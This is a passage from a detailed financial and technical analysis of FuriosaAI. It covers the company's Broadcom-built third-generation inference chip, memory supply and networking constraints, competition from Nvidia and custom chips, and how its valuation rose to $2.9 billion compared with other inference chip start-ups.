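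With 48 TB/s of memory bandwidth, the chip could generate up to about 686 tokens per second for one user of a 70-billion-parameter model with 8-bit weights. Two RNGD cards could generate at most 43. A trillion-parameter model with 4-bit weights takes up 500 GB, which would leave 76 GB of the chip's memory for users' caches. The chip could read its entire memory in 12 milliseconds, compared with 32 for RNGD, so long conversations would slow it down less.

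FuriosaAI hasn't published the third-generation chip's power use, so outsiders can't yet check whether it keeps RNGD's main advantage, power efficiency. The chip could draw up to 5,760 watts and still match RNGD's memory bandwidth per watt. It will almost certainly draw much less, but probably still too much for the air-cooled server rooms that suit RNGD.

### What Broadcom supplies

The companies announced their partnership on 27 May 2026, the day before the National Growth Fund's committee approved its investment. FuriosaAI contributes the chip's basic design, which builds on RNGD's Tensor Contraction Processor, and the software. Broadcom's contribution covers four areas:

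- Packaging for the dies and memory stacks
- Ready-made circuit designs for Ethernet and PCIe connections
- Ethernet switches, which pass data between chips
- A "turnkey" service, in which Broadcom manages the work of turning a design into finished chips

Broadcom already had a packaging platform for more than 6,000 square millimetres of silicon and up to 12 HBM stacks, according to its announcement published by TechPowerUp. FuriosaAI also plans to use 12 stacks. It hasn't said whether it will use that platform, but Broadcom evidently has experience with that many stacks.

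Industry sources cited in TrendForce's *Broadcom Partners With FuriosaAI on 2nm AI Chip Reportedly Made by TSMC* (2026) said Broadcom had kept its turnkey prices high, at a level meant for companies like Google, despite limited technical advantages over competitors. Some large customers left because of the cost, so Broadcom began seeking business from chip start-ups. That may have given FuriosaAI room to negotiate. But its Korean rivals Rebellions and DeepX were reportedly considering Broadcom too, and could end up with similar packaging and networking.

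### Why large models need many linked chips

Connecting hundreds of chips can be useful even if a trillion-parameter model fits on one. The main reason is that mixture-of-experts models, which use only a few of their many blocks for each token, run much more efficiently when many chips pool their users' requests.

Suppose each layer of a model has 256 experts and uses eight of them per token. If one chip serves 64 users, each expert gets an average of two tokens per pass (64 × 8 ÷ 256), so the chip fetches an expert's weights from memory to process only those two tokens. If 64 chips instead pool their 4,096 users, each chip can hold four experts from every layer, and each expert gets an average of 128 tokens per pass, so the chips do far more work for each weight they fetch.

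In exchange, the chips have to send each other a lot of data. Suppose the model has 60 layers and represents a token with 7,000 one-byte numbers. Sending one token to eight experts in every layer takes about 3.4 MB, or 215 MB for the 64 users on each chip. The time this takes depends on the link:

| Step | Time per pass |
|---|---|
| Reading one chip's share of the weights (7.8 GB) | 0.16 ms |
| Sending tokens to experts at 900 GB/s | 0.24 ms |
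| Sending tokens to experts over RNGD's PCIe link, at 64 GB/s | 3.4 ms |

Sending the experts' results back then takes at least as long again. With links as slow as RNGD's, the new chips would spend most of their time waiting for data from each other, so the faster memory would be largely wasted.

The model selects experts separately for each token, so any chip may need to send data to any other. FuriosaAI (2026) therefore prioritized a network that can connect all the chips. Charlie Kawwas, who runs Broadcom's chip business, said in the same announcement that inference speed increasingly depends on communication between servers and racks. Broadcom sells equipment for this communication, but the example above suggests Kawwas is right about large models.

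### Ethernet against NVLink

NVLink, Nvidia's own technology, carries 900 GB/s in each direction on the B200, the faster speed in the table above. Nvidia sells racks that link 72 GPUs with it. 이 reported that FuriosaAI wants to overcome this advantage by building Broadcom's Ethernet links into the chip itself.

Ethernet is an open standard that most data centres already use, so buyers can choose among suppliers of switches and cables. In April 2025, Broadcom published open specifications for connecting AI chips over Ethernet, according to insideHPC's *Broadcom Ships Tomahawk 6 102.4 Tbps Switch* (2025).

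Tomahawk 6, the switch named in that title, carries 102.4 terabits per second, enough for 512 links of 200 gigabits each. One switch can therefore join 512 chips if each chip has one link to it. To match the B200's 900 GB/s, each chip would need 36 links, one to each of 36 switches. This network would still connect 512 chips, about seven times as many as one of Nvidia's racks. FuriosaAI has not announced how many links its chip will have.

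Nvidia already sells a complete rack with widely used software. FuriosaAI's software has so far mainly managed a few cards in one server, and coordinating hundreds of chips is much harder. Ethernet would also offer only limited independence, because FuriosaAI would get its links, packaging and probably its switches from Broadcom.

### Where the memory will come from

The industry source who said HBM was almost impossible to find questioned how a start-up could get 12 stacks for every chip. A FuriosaAI official replied that if competitive hardware and software make the chip a commercial success, the memory problem will solve itself.

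This reply has some merit, since memory makers prefer customers with proven demand. But FuriosaAI has to order the memory months before it can sell any chips. The shortage threatens development less, because 500 test chips would need only 6,000 memory stacks. It becomes serious when the company tries to produce thousands of chips for customers.

The 80,000 stacks in 40,000 RNGD cards are enough for only about 6,700 of the new chips:

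| | As RNGD cards | As third-generation chips |
|---|---|---|
| Number of products | 40,000 | About 6,700 |
| Total memory | 1.92 million GB | 3.84 million GB |
| Total memory speed | 60,000 TB/s | 320,000 TB/s |
| Price needed for $320 million in sales | $8,000 | $48,000 |

FuriosaAI would therefore get much more computing out of each stack, but it would have to charge six times RNGD's assumed price to earn the same revenue per stack. The 6,700 chips would fill only 13 groups of 512, so two or three large customers could take the whole supply.

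Packaging faults could waste more of the memory. If each stack had a 1% chance of a bad connection, about 2% of RNGD packages and 11% of 12-stack packages would fail. One bad connection in a 12-stack package could ruin the other 11 stacks and both compute dies.

Industry observers quoted by 전 think FuriosaAI chose Broadcom, despite the cost, because Broadcom can secure scarce memory and factory capacity. This explanation is more convincing than the company's own, since memory makers have good reason to keep such a large customer supplied. *삼성전자, HBM·파운드리 협력 강조…AI ASIC 시장 겨냥* (박, 2026) reports that Broadcom's AI chip revenue was $16.7 billion in the third quarter of its 2026 financial year and that the company expects $230 billion for the whole of 2028.

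In July, Samsung also agreed to work with Broadcom on memory and chip manufacturing worth more than $200 billion through 2030. Kim (2026), in *Samsung wins $200 billion order to supply chips to Broadcom*, called this a contract, but 박 described it as a memorandum of understanding, which usually leaves firm quantities and prices for later. The manufacturing agreement covers Samsung's 2-nanometre process, so it won't directly help a chip made by TSMC, but the memory agreement could, because Samsung plans to supply HBM for Broadcom's next accelerators.

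Broadcom's purchasing power helps FuriosaAI only if Broadcom sets aside some of the memory for it. If memory cost $15 per GB, the memory for 6,700 chips would cost about $58 million, which is small compared with an agreement worth roughly $40 billion a year. Broadcom could easily spare that much memory, but it would also lose little by serving Google or OpenAI first. Neither Broadcom nor FuriosaAI has said whether their agreement guarantees FuriosaAI any memory.

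### What development will cost

TrendForce reported that Korean industry estimates put the Broadcom contract "in the 200 billion won range". In Korean usage, this normally means 200 to 300 billion won, or roughly $150 million to $230 million, which is 24% to 37% of the Series D. It is unclear whether the sum covers only development or also some finished chips.

FuriosaAI also has to pay its own engineers. 이 reported in July that the company was planning research and development worth roughly a trillion won or more, including money from the National Growth Fund, with much of it going to the third-generation chip. Even one trillion won is more than the 820 billion won the company raised, some of which has to pay for RNGD production.

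The funding announcement on Design & Reuse doesn't divide the money between the two chips. Making 40,000 RNGD cards might take 26% to 39% of the round at the costs assumed earlier, before counting any payments from customers. Adding Broadcom's contract brings the total to between half and three quarters. The rest must cover FuriosaAI's own work on the new chip, software for RNGD, and general running costs. A reasonable guess is that a third to a half of the round will go to the third-generation chip.

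That would probably get FuriosaAI as far as working samples. Mass production would require another large payment for memory and wafers before customers paid, so the company would need strong RNGD sales, another funding round or a stock market listing by then.

### Rivals on sale by 2028

FuriosaAI expects the first samples of its third-generation chip in the first half of 2028. RNGD took 20 months to get from first samples to mass production, and at that pace the new chip would reach mass production between September 2029 and February 2030. To sell it in 2028, FuriosaAI would have to move much faster with a far more complicated product. Broadcom's experience should help, but a launch in 2029 seems more likely.

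Nvidia's Rubin already exceeds the new chip's planned arithmetic speed. NVIDIA's *3 Ways NVFP4 Accelerates AI Training and Inference* lists Rubin at 50 petaflops for 4-bit inference. FuriosaAI's chip would have about two thirds of that, but twice Rubin's 288 GB of memory and more than twice its 22 TB/s of memory bandwidth. It could still compete at generating answers, where memory bandwidth matters most.

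By 2028, however, Nvidia should have moved on from Rubin. In its 2025 roadmap, it planned Rubin Ultra for the second half of 2027, with 100 petaflops and a terabyte of HBM4E, followed by a new generation called Feynman in 2028. AMD plans its MI500 accelerators for 2027. Both companies will also compete with FuriosaAI for the advanced memory these products use.

The largest buyers are also designing their own chips. 전 reported that FuriosaAI is targeting hyperscalers, the companies that run the world's biggest data centres, but Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta all have their own accelerators. OpenAI and Broadcom unveiled an inference chip called Jalapeño in June 2026 after developing it for nine months, according to Shilov's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reported that Jalapeño was more efficient than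 Nvidia's Blackwell chips and had higher throughput.

OpenAI built Jalapeño for its own services, so other companies can't buy it instead of FuriosaAI's chip. But Jalapeño makes OpenAI a less likely customer for FuriosaAI and gives Broadcom another large client that needs memory. FuriosaAI may have a better chance with cloud companies and government-backed projects that want to run very large models but can't afford to develop their own chips.

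## How the valuation rose from $735 million to $2.9 billion

Between July 2025 and October 2026, FuriosaAI's headline valuation rose 3.9-fold, from $735 million to $2.9 billion. Some of the increase is the new cash, and the price of an existing share rose only about threefold. Several other inference chip companies saw similar increases over the same period. FuriosaAI's expected price was already close to its final level by January 2026, before the company announced most of the customers and partners it now cites.

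### Valuations since 2025

Public figures for FuriosaAI's value before 2025 are patchy. By then it had raised about $121 million in total.

| Date | Event | New money | Value before the new money | Value after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Meta's takeover offer, declined | | $800 million | |
| July 2025 | Series C bridge | 170 billion won ($125 million) | 830 billion won (about $610 million) | 1 trillion won ($735 million) |
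| January 2026 | Price expected for the Series D | | About 3 trillion won (basis unclear) | |
| June 2026 | KB Securities' estimate | 800 billion won | 3 trillion won | 3.8 trillion won |
| October 2026 | Series D | 820 billion won ($620 million) | 2.98 trillion won (about $2.28 billion) | 3.8 trillion won ($2.9 billion) |

The $735 million valuation FuriosaAI announced in July 2025 included the new cash, although the company said only that it was "currently valued at $735 million". It converted 170 billion won to $125 million, a rate of 1,360 won to the dollar, which makes $735 million equal to 1 trillion won. WOWTALE's figures in won add up to the same total. For $735 million to be the pre-money value, the exchange rate would have had to be about 1,130 won to the dollar, far below the actual rate that summer.

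### Meta's offer

Meta offered $800 million for the whole company in early 2025. FuriosaAI refused, and Verdict's only explanation is that it chose to continue growing independently. Korean newspapers reported at the time that the two sides had disagreed about post-takeover strategy and organisation, not price.

Soon after Meta's offer, FuriosaAI accepted a lower price in its July bridge round, which valued the company at about $610 million before the new cash. Meta had offered 31% more. The pre-money figure is the right comparison because Meta's purchase would not have included the bridge money. Buyers normally pay extra for control, and the bridge investors were buying small stakes.

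Rejecting Meta's $800 million offer so far looks profitable on paper. The people who owned FuriosaAI in March 2025 held 83% of it after the bridge round and about 65% after the Series D, assuming they neither bought nor sold shares. At a $2.9 billion valuation, 65% is worth $1.89 billion, or 2.4 times Meta's offer. But Meta would have paid them in 2025, whereas most of them can't easily sell their shares before a stock market listing. If they could have earned 10% a year on the $800 million until September 2028, FuriosaAI would have to list then at about $1.7 billion, 40% below its Series D valuation, for them to do equally well.

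### What the multiple measures

Going by the headline figures, the Series D quadrupled FuriosaAI's valuation, as Dina wrote. But the $620 million raised would make the company worth more even if nobody's opinion of the business had changed.

Suppose FuriosaAI had 10 million shares after the 2025 round, each worth $73.50. If it issued no others before the Series D, a pre-money valuation of $2.28 billion makes each share worth $228. The new investors then get about 2.72 million shares for their $620 million, bringing the total to 12.72 million shares worth $2.9 billion. A shareholder with a million shares owns 7.9% of the company instead of 10%, but the stake's value has grown 3.1 times, from $73.5 million to $228 million.

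| Comparison | In dollars | In won |
|---|---|---|
| Post-money 2025 to post-money 2026 (the headline) | 3.9 times | 3.8 times |
| Post-money 2025 to pre-money 2026 (the price of a share) | 3.1 times | 3.0 times |
| Pre-money 2025 to pre-money 2026 | 3.7 times | 3.6 times |

The dollar multiples are slightly higher because the won gained about 4% against the dollar between the two announcements. It had been much weaker on 5 June, when it opened at 1,529 to the dollar, its lowest level in more than 17 years. At that rate, 3.8 trillion won was worth $2.49 billion, or 3.4 times the 2025 figure. The won's recovery added about $400 million to the dollar valuation between June and October, although the valuation in won hadn't changed.

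The stakes given earlier, about 21% for the Series D investors together and 9.7% for the National Growth Fund, are based on every preferred share converting into one ordinary share.

### What changed at the company, and when

Since July 2025, FuriosaAI has put RNGD into mass production, started live services with Samsung SDS and Upstage, signed up Broadcom for its next chip, and considerably improved RNGD's software.

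KoreaTechDesk put the valuation at around 3 trillion won in January, before the Samsung SDS service opened and before the Broadcom partnership, the Stockholm project and the third-generation design. SiliconANGLE's *AI chip developer FuriosaAI reportedly raising up to $500M* (2026) noted that Bloomberg's report that month gave no valuation, so the January figure comes from only one outlet, but the final pre-money value was almost identical. The later developments may have persuaded investors to accept the price, but they don't seem to have raised it.

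The main event at the company between July and January was the arrival of the first 4,000 RNGD units. Reaching production can raise a valuation sharply even if the market doesn't change. If investors think a chip company will be worth $2 billion if it can manufacture in volume and nothing if it can't, they should value it at about $740 million when its chance of success is 37%, and at $2 billion when success is certain.

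FuriosaAI's chance of reaching production was probably well above 37% in July 2025. Its RNGD chip already worked, LG had just approved it after seven months of tests, and TSMC had long experience with the manufacturing process. Starting production removed a real risk, but probably not one large enough to triple the share price.

### The repricing of inference chip companies

Investors came to value AI chip startups more highly during the same months. The largest event was Nvidia's deal with Groq, an American rival of FuriosaAI. In September 2025 Groq announced new financing at a post-money valuation of $6.9 billion. In December Nvidia agreed to license Groq's technology and hire its founder and other senior staff for a reported $20 billion, nearly three times the September valuation. Groq stayed formally independent, so the deal was not a takeover or a funding round. News of FuriosaAI's fundraising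 broke less than four weeks later.

| Company | Earlier figure | Later figure | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groq | $6.9 billion, September 2025 | $20 billion, December 2025 (Nvidia deal) | 2.9 times |
| Cerebras | $8.1 billion, September 2025 | $23 billion, February 2026 | 2.8 times |
| SambaNova | $1.6 billion, December 2025 (takeover talks) | $10 billion, June 2026 (target) | 6 times |
| Rebellions | $1.4 billion, September 2025 | $2.3 billion, by July 2026 | 1.6 times |
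| FuriosaAI | $735 million, July 2025 | $2.9 billion, October 2026 | 3.9 times |

Cerebras, another American company, makes chips the size of a whole wafer. Its February valuation includes $1 billion of new cash. Without that cash, its existing shares were worth about 2.7 times as much as five months earlier.

SambaNova's increase is the most dramatic and the least certain. In December 2025, the press reported that Intel was close to buying the company for about $1.6 billion including debt, but Intel did not complete the purchase. By June, Hess reported, SambaNova hoped to raise $800 million to $1 billion at a $10 billion valuation. That figure was a target at the time, and it came from Lip-Bu Tan, who is both SambaNova's executive chairman and Intel's chief executive.

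d-Matrix, an American start-up whose backers include Microsoft, gives a single useful price. Bloomberg's *Microsoft-Backed D-Matrix Hits $2 Billion Value as Qatar Invests* (2025) reported that it raised $275 million in November 2025 at a valuation of $2 billion. That was before the Groq deal, so a price in the low billions for a small inference chip company did not depend on that deal or on Korean state money.

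The closest comparison is Rebellions, another South Korean company that sells similar chips and took money from the National Growth Fund. Bloomberg's *AI Chip Startup Rebellions Gets Funds at $1.4 Billion Value* (2025) reports that it raised $250 million from Arm and others in September 2025 at a $1.4 billion valuation. 황 (2026), in *리벨리온, 내년 상반기 코스피 상장 추진⋯美 ADR도 검토*, put its value at $2.3 billion in July 2026. If that includes the 640 billion won Rebellions raised in March, the existing shares rose to only about 1.3 times their September price.

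If FuriosaAI's shares had risen as much as those of the American companies Groq and Cerebras, about 2.8 times, its pre-money valuation would have been $2.06 billion, or 90% of the actual figure. If they had risen only as much as those of the Korean company Rebellions, the valuation would have been just under $1 billion.

FuriosaAI's low starting price probably explains part of the increase. In 2025 it needed cash to start production and sold shares for less than Meta had offered, which valued it at about half as much as Rebellions. It is now worth somewhat more than Rebellions. The sector's repricing seems to explain most of the increase, judging mainly by the timing. But FuriosaAI needed a chip in production to benefit from the repricing, and investors had reason to think the 2025 price was too low.

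These valuations are not independent, because some of the companies share investors, and an investor who is wrong about inference chips would be wrong about more than one of them. Infinitum and Cisco backed both Groq and FuriosaAI. The Korea Development Bank has invested in FuriosaAI and Rebellions. The Mirae Asset group invested in d-Matrix and Rebellions, and its securities arm advised FuriosaAI on the Series D.

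### How far the price is ahead of sales

FuriosaAI's valuation of 3.8 trillion won is 667 times its 2025 revenue of 5.7 billion won. In July, 박 of the Electronic Times compared valuation with revenue for Korea's three main AI chip designers and found ratios of up to about 800.

| Company | Valuation | 2025 revenue | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepX | 2.85 trillion won | 3.3 billion won | 864 |
| FuriosaAI | 3.8 trillion won | 5.7 billion won | 667 |
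| Rebellions | 3 to 3.5 trillion won | 32 billion won | 94 to 109 |
| Groq | $6.9 billion | About $500 million (its forecast) | 14 |

DeepX mainly makes low-power chips for devices such as cameras and robots, so it is less comparable to FuriosaAI. The figure for Rebellions is a range because sources disagree. 박 gave 3.4 trillion won for FuriosaAI and about 3 trillion won for Rebellions, but may have swapped the two, since the $2.3 billion that 황 reported for Rebellions was about 3.5 trillion won at June's exchange rate and FuriosaAI's pre-money value was about 3 trillion won.

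FuriosaAI's ratio for 2025 is a poor guide to its prospects, because RNGD wasn't yet in mass production. The ratio would fall to 18 if the company sold all 20,000 of this year's cards at the $8,000 assumed earlier, and to 9 if it sold all 40,000 planned for 2027. Both figures are within the range that investors pay for fast-growing technology companies, but the company would have to sell everything it makes to reach them.

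Asia Business Outlook reported that FuriosaAI's revenue fell 18.3% in 2024 to $2.3 million, and that it made a net loss of $109 million. Much of this loss was probably not cash, since the company had raised only about $121 million by then. Under international accounting rules, companies often record convertible preferred shares as debt. When the company becomes more valuable, the recorded debt grows, and the increase counts as a loss. If FuriosaAI uses this treatment, the threefold rise in its share price could produce a very large paper loss in its 2026 accounts.

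A Series D investor cares more about future sales. Suppose these investors want to earn 25% a year until a listing in October 2028, and FuriosaAI issues no more shares before then. The company would have to be worth $2.9 billion × 1.25², or about $4.5 billion. The sales it would need depend on what the stock market is willing to pay:

| Assumption about the market in 2028 | Annual revenue needed | RNGD cards at $8,000 |
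|---|---|---|
| 20 times revenue, for a company still growing very fast | $227 million | 28,000 |
| 10 times revenue | $453 million | 57,000 |
| 30 times profit, with a profit of 20% of revenue | $755 million | 94,000 |

FuriosaAI's 2027 production plan includes enough cards for the first row. The second row needs about 40% more than planned, and the third needs more than twice the planned number. The third-generation chip could make up the difference, since selling 9,400 chips at $48,000 each would bring in $453 million. But FuriosaAI probably won't sell the chip in quantity before 2029.

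Another funding round would raise the target. If FuriosaAI had to raise $700 million to put the new chip into production, it would need to be worth at least $5.2 billion for the Series D investors to earn the same return. At 10 times revenue, that valuation would require $523 million in sales.

These figures all apply to an investor who is sure the plan will work. Suppose instead that investors see a 30% chance of success and expect to lose everything otherwise. FuriosaAI would then have to be worth about $15 billion if it succeeded, which at 10 times revenue means $1.5 billion in annual sales. That is about 31,000 third-generation chips, which would require a far larger supply of memory than the company has today. Nvidia's $20 billion deal for Groq makes an outcome of that size imaginable, and may also explain why investors will pay 667 times last year's revenue for a modest chance of one.

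### Why an ordinary share may be worth less

FuriosaAI's post-money valuation treats all its shares as equally valuable, but the new ones are probably preferred shares, whose holders are paid before ordinary shareholders if the company fails.

For simplicity, assume that only the Series D investors have this protection and that there are two equally likely outcomes. Either FuriosaAI becomes worth $4.35 billion, or a buyer takes it over for $310 million.

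- In the good outcome, the Series D investors convert their shares and end up with 1.5 times their money. Each ordinary share is also worth 1.5 times the Series D price.
- In the bad outcome, the Series D investors take the whole $310 million, which is half of what they paid. The ordinary shareholders get nothing.

On average, the Series D investors get back what they paid, so the price is fair for them. An ordinary share is worth only 75% of that price, and the whole company is worth $2.33 billion rather than $2.9 billion.

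The gap in value between preferred and ordinary shares is impossible to calculate because the terms are secret. It is probably smaller if investors think failure is unlikely, and it generally disappears at a successful listing, when preferred shares usually convert into ordinary ones. Until then, an employee would be unwise to value ordinary shares at the Series D price.

### Does the state's role make the price less informative?

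The National Growth Fund has aims besides profit, so the price it pays is weaker evidence of value than the price a private investor pays. Its approval process offers little reassurance about that price. In October the National Assembly examined the fund in its yearly audit of government bodies. *국민성장펀드 투자심의 공정성 논란* (박, 2026) reported that the fund management committee had approved all 30 proposals it received, and that critics accused some members of having direct interests in companies seeking money. Lee Eok-won, the regulator's chairman, replied that the fund has review procedures and safeguards against conflicts of interest.

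Critics at the same hearing called the review little more than a rubber stamp, according to 김 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 200조로 덩치 키우는 국민성장펀드…심의·쏠림·손실보전 '논란'*. Staff may drop weak proposals before the committee sees them, so a perfect approval rate doesn't by itself show that the review is lax. But when the committee approves every proposal, outsiders can't use its approval to judge whether a price is good.

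The fund also has a lot of money to invest. On 30 November 박 reported in Edaily that FuriosaAI and Rebellions had together received 620 billion won, or 40.4% of the direct investments the Advanced Strategic Industry Fund had approved this year. The article's headline referred to growing doubts that their valuations could rise further. The percentage implies total approvals of about 1.5 trillion won. The fund plans 15 trillion won of direct investment over five years, an average of 3 trillion a year, so it is investing at about half the planned pace. This gives it a reason to prefer large deals and not to argue much about price.

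But private and foreign investors supplied about 400 billion won of the round. The press release on Design & Reuse gives a single valuation, and investors in the same round normally pay the same price per share, although FuriosaAI has not published the price or said who bought which class of shares. The price expected in January also came before the fund's decision, but the fund had opened in December, so investors could already guess that the state might take part.

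The foreign investors' $110 million bought only about 3.8% of FuriosaAI, so the price is reasonable evidence of what well-informed investors will pay for a small part of the company, but weaker evidence of what the whole company would sell for. Meta's $800 million offer is the only publicly known bid for all of it. The fund's main effect was probably to increase the amount raised. Without the fund's 370 billion won, FuriosaAI would have had to raise less or offer a lower price to attract more private money.

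### Plans for a stock market listing

A listing, now planned for the second half of 2028, would give FuriosaAI its first market price. 박 said all three Korean designers were cautious about listing because of the gap between their sales and their valuations. If they listed before showing solid sales, buyers in the public offering might not pay as much as private investors had. FuriosaAI had planned to collect the Series D money by early August, but it announced the completed round almost three months later.

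Rebellions will go public first. It plans to list on Kospi, Korea's main stock exchange, in the first half of 2027, with JPMorgan and Samsung Securities managing the sale. Its chief executive, Park Sung-hyun, told Reuters that the Korean market was the priority and that the company might later sell American depositary receipts, which let investors trade a foreign company's shares in the United States. *Rebellions' IPO plan tests market appetite for inference chips* (Wang, 2026) describes the listing as a test of whether public-market investors will share private investors' enthusiasm for these companies.

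FuriosaAI will learn from Rebellions' listing without taking the risk itself. Public investors will have a year or more to get used to valuing a Korean inference chip company, and bankers will use Rebellions' share price as a starting point for FuriosaAI's. If Rebellions' shares fall well below the price of its last private round, FuriosaAI would find it hard to raise more money at 3.8 trillion won, just when it needs cash for its third-generation chip.

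Waiting until 2028 also disadvantages the earliest shareholders. By then, NAVER, DSC Investment and KDB Capital will have held their first shares for eleven years, longer than many venture funds last. They could sell to other private investors, but usually at a discount. 2028 is also close to the planned launch of the third-generation chip. If the chip is delayed to 2029, as seems likely, FuriosaAI will have to list based on RNGD's sales or postpone the listing again.
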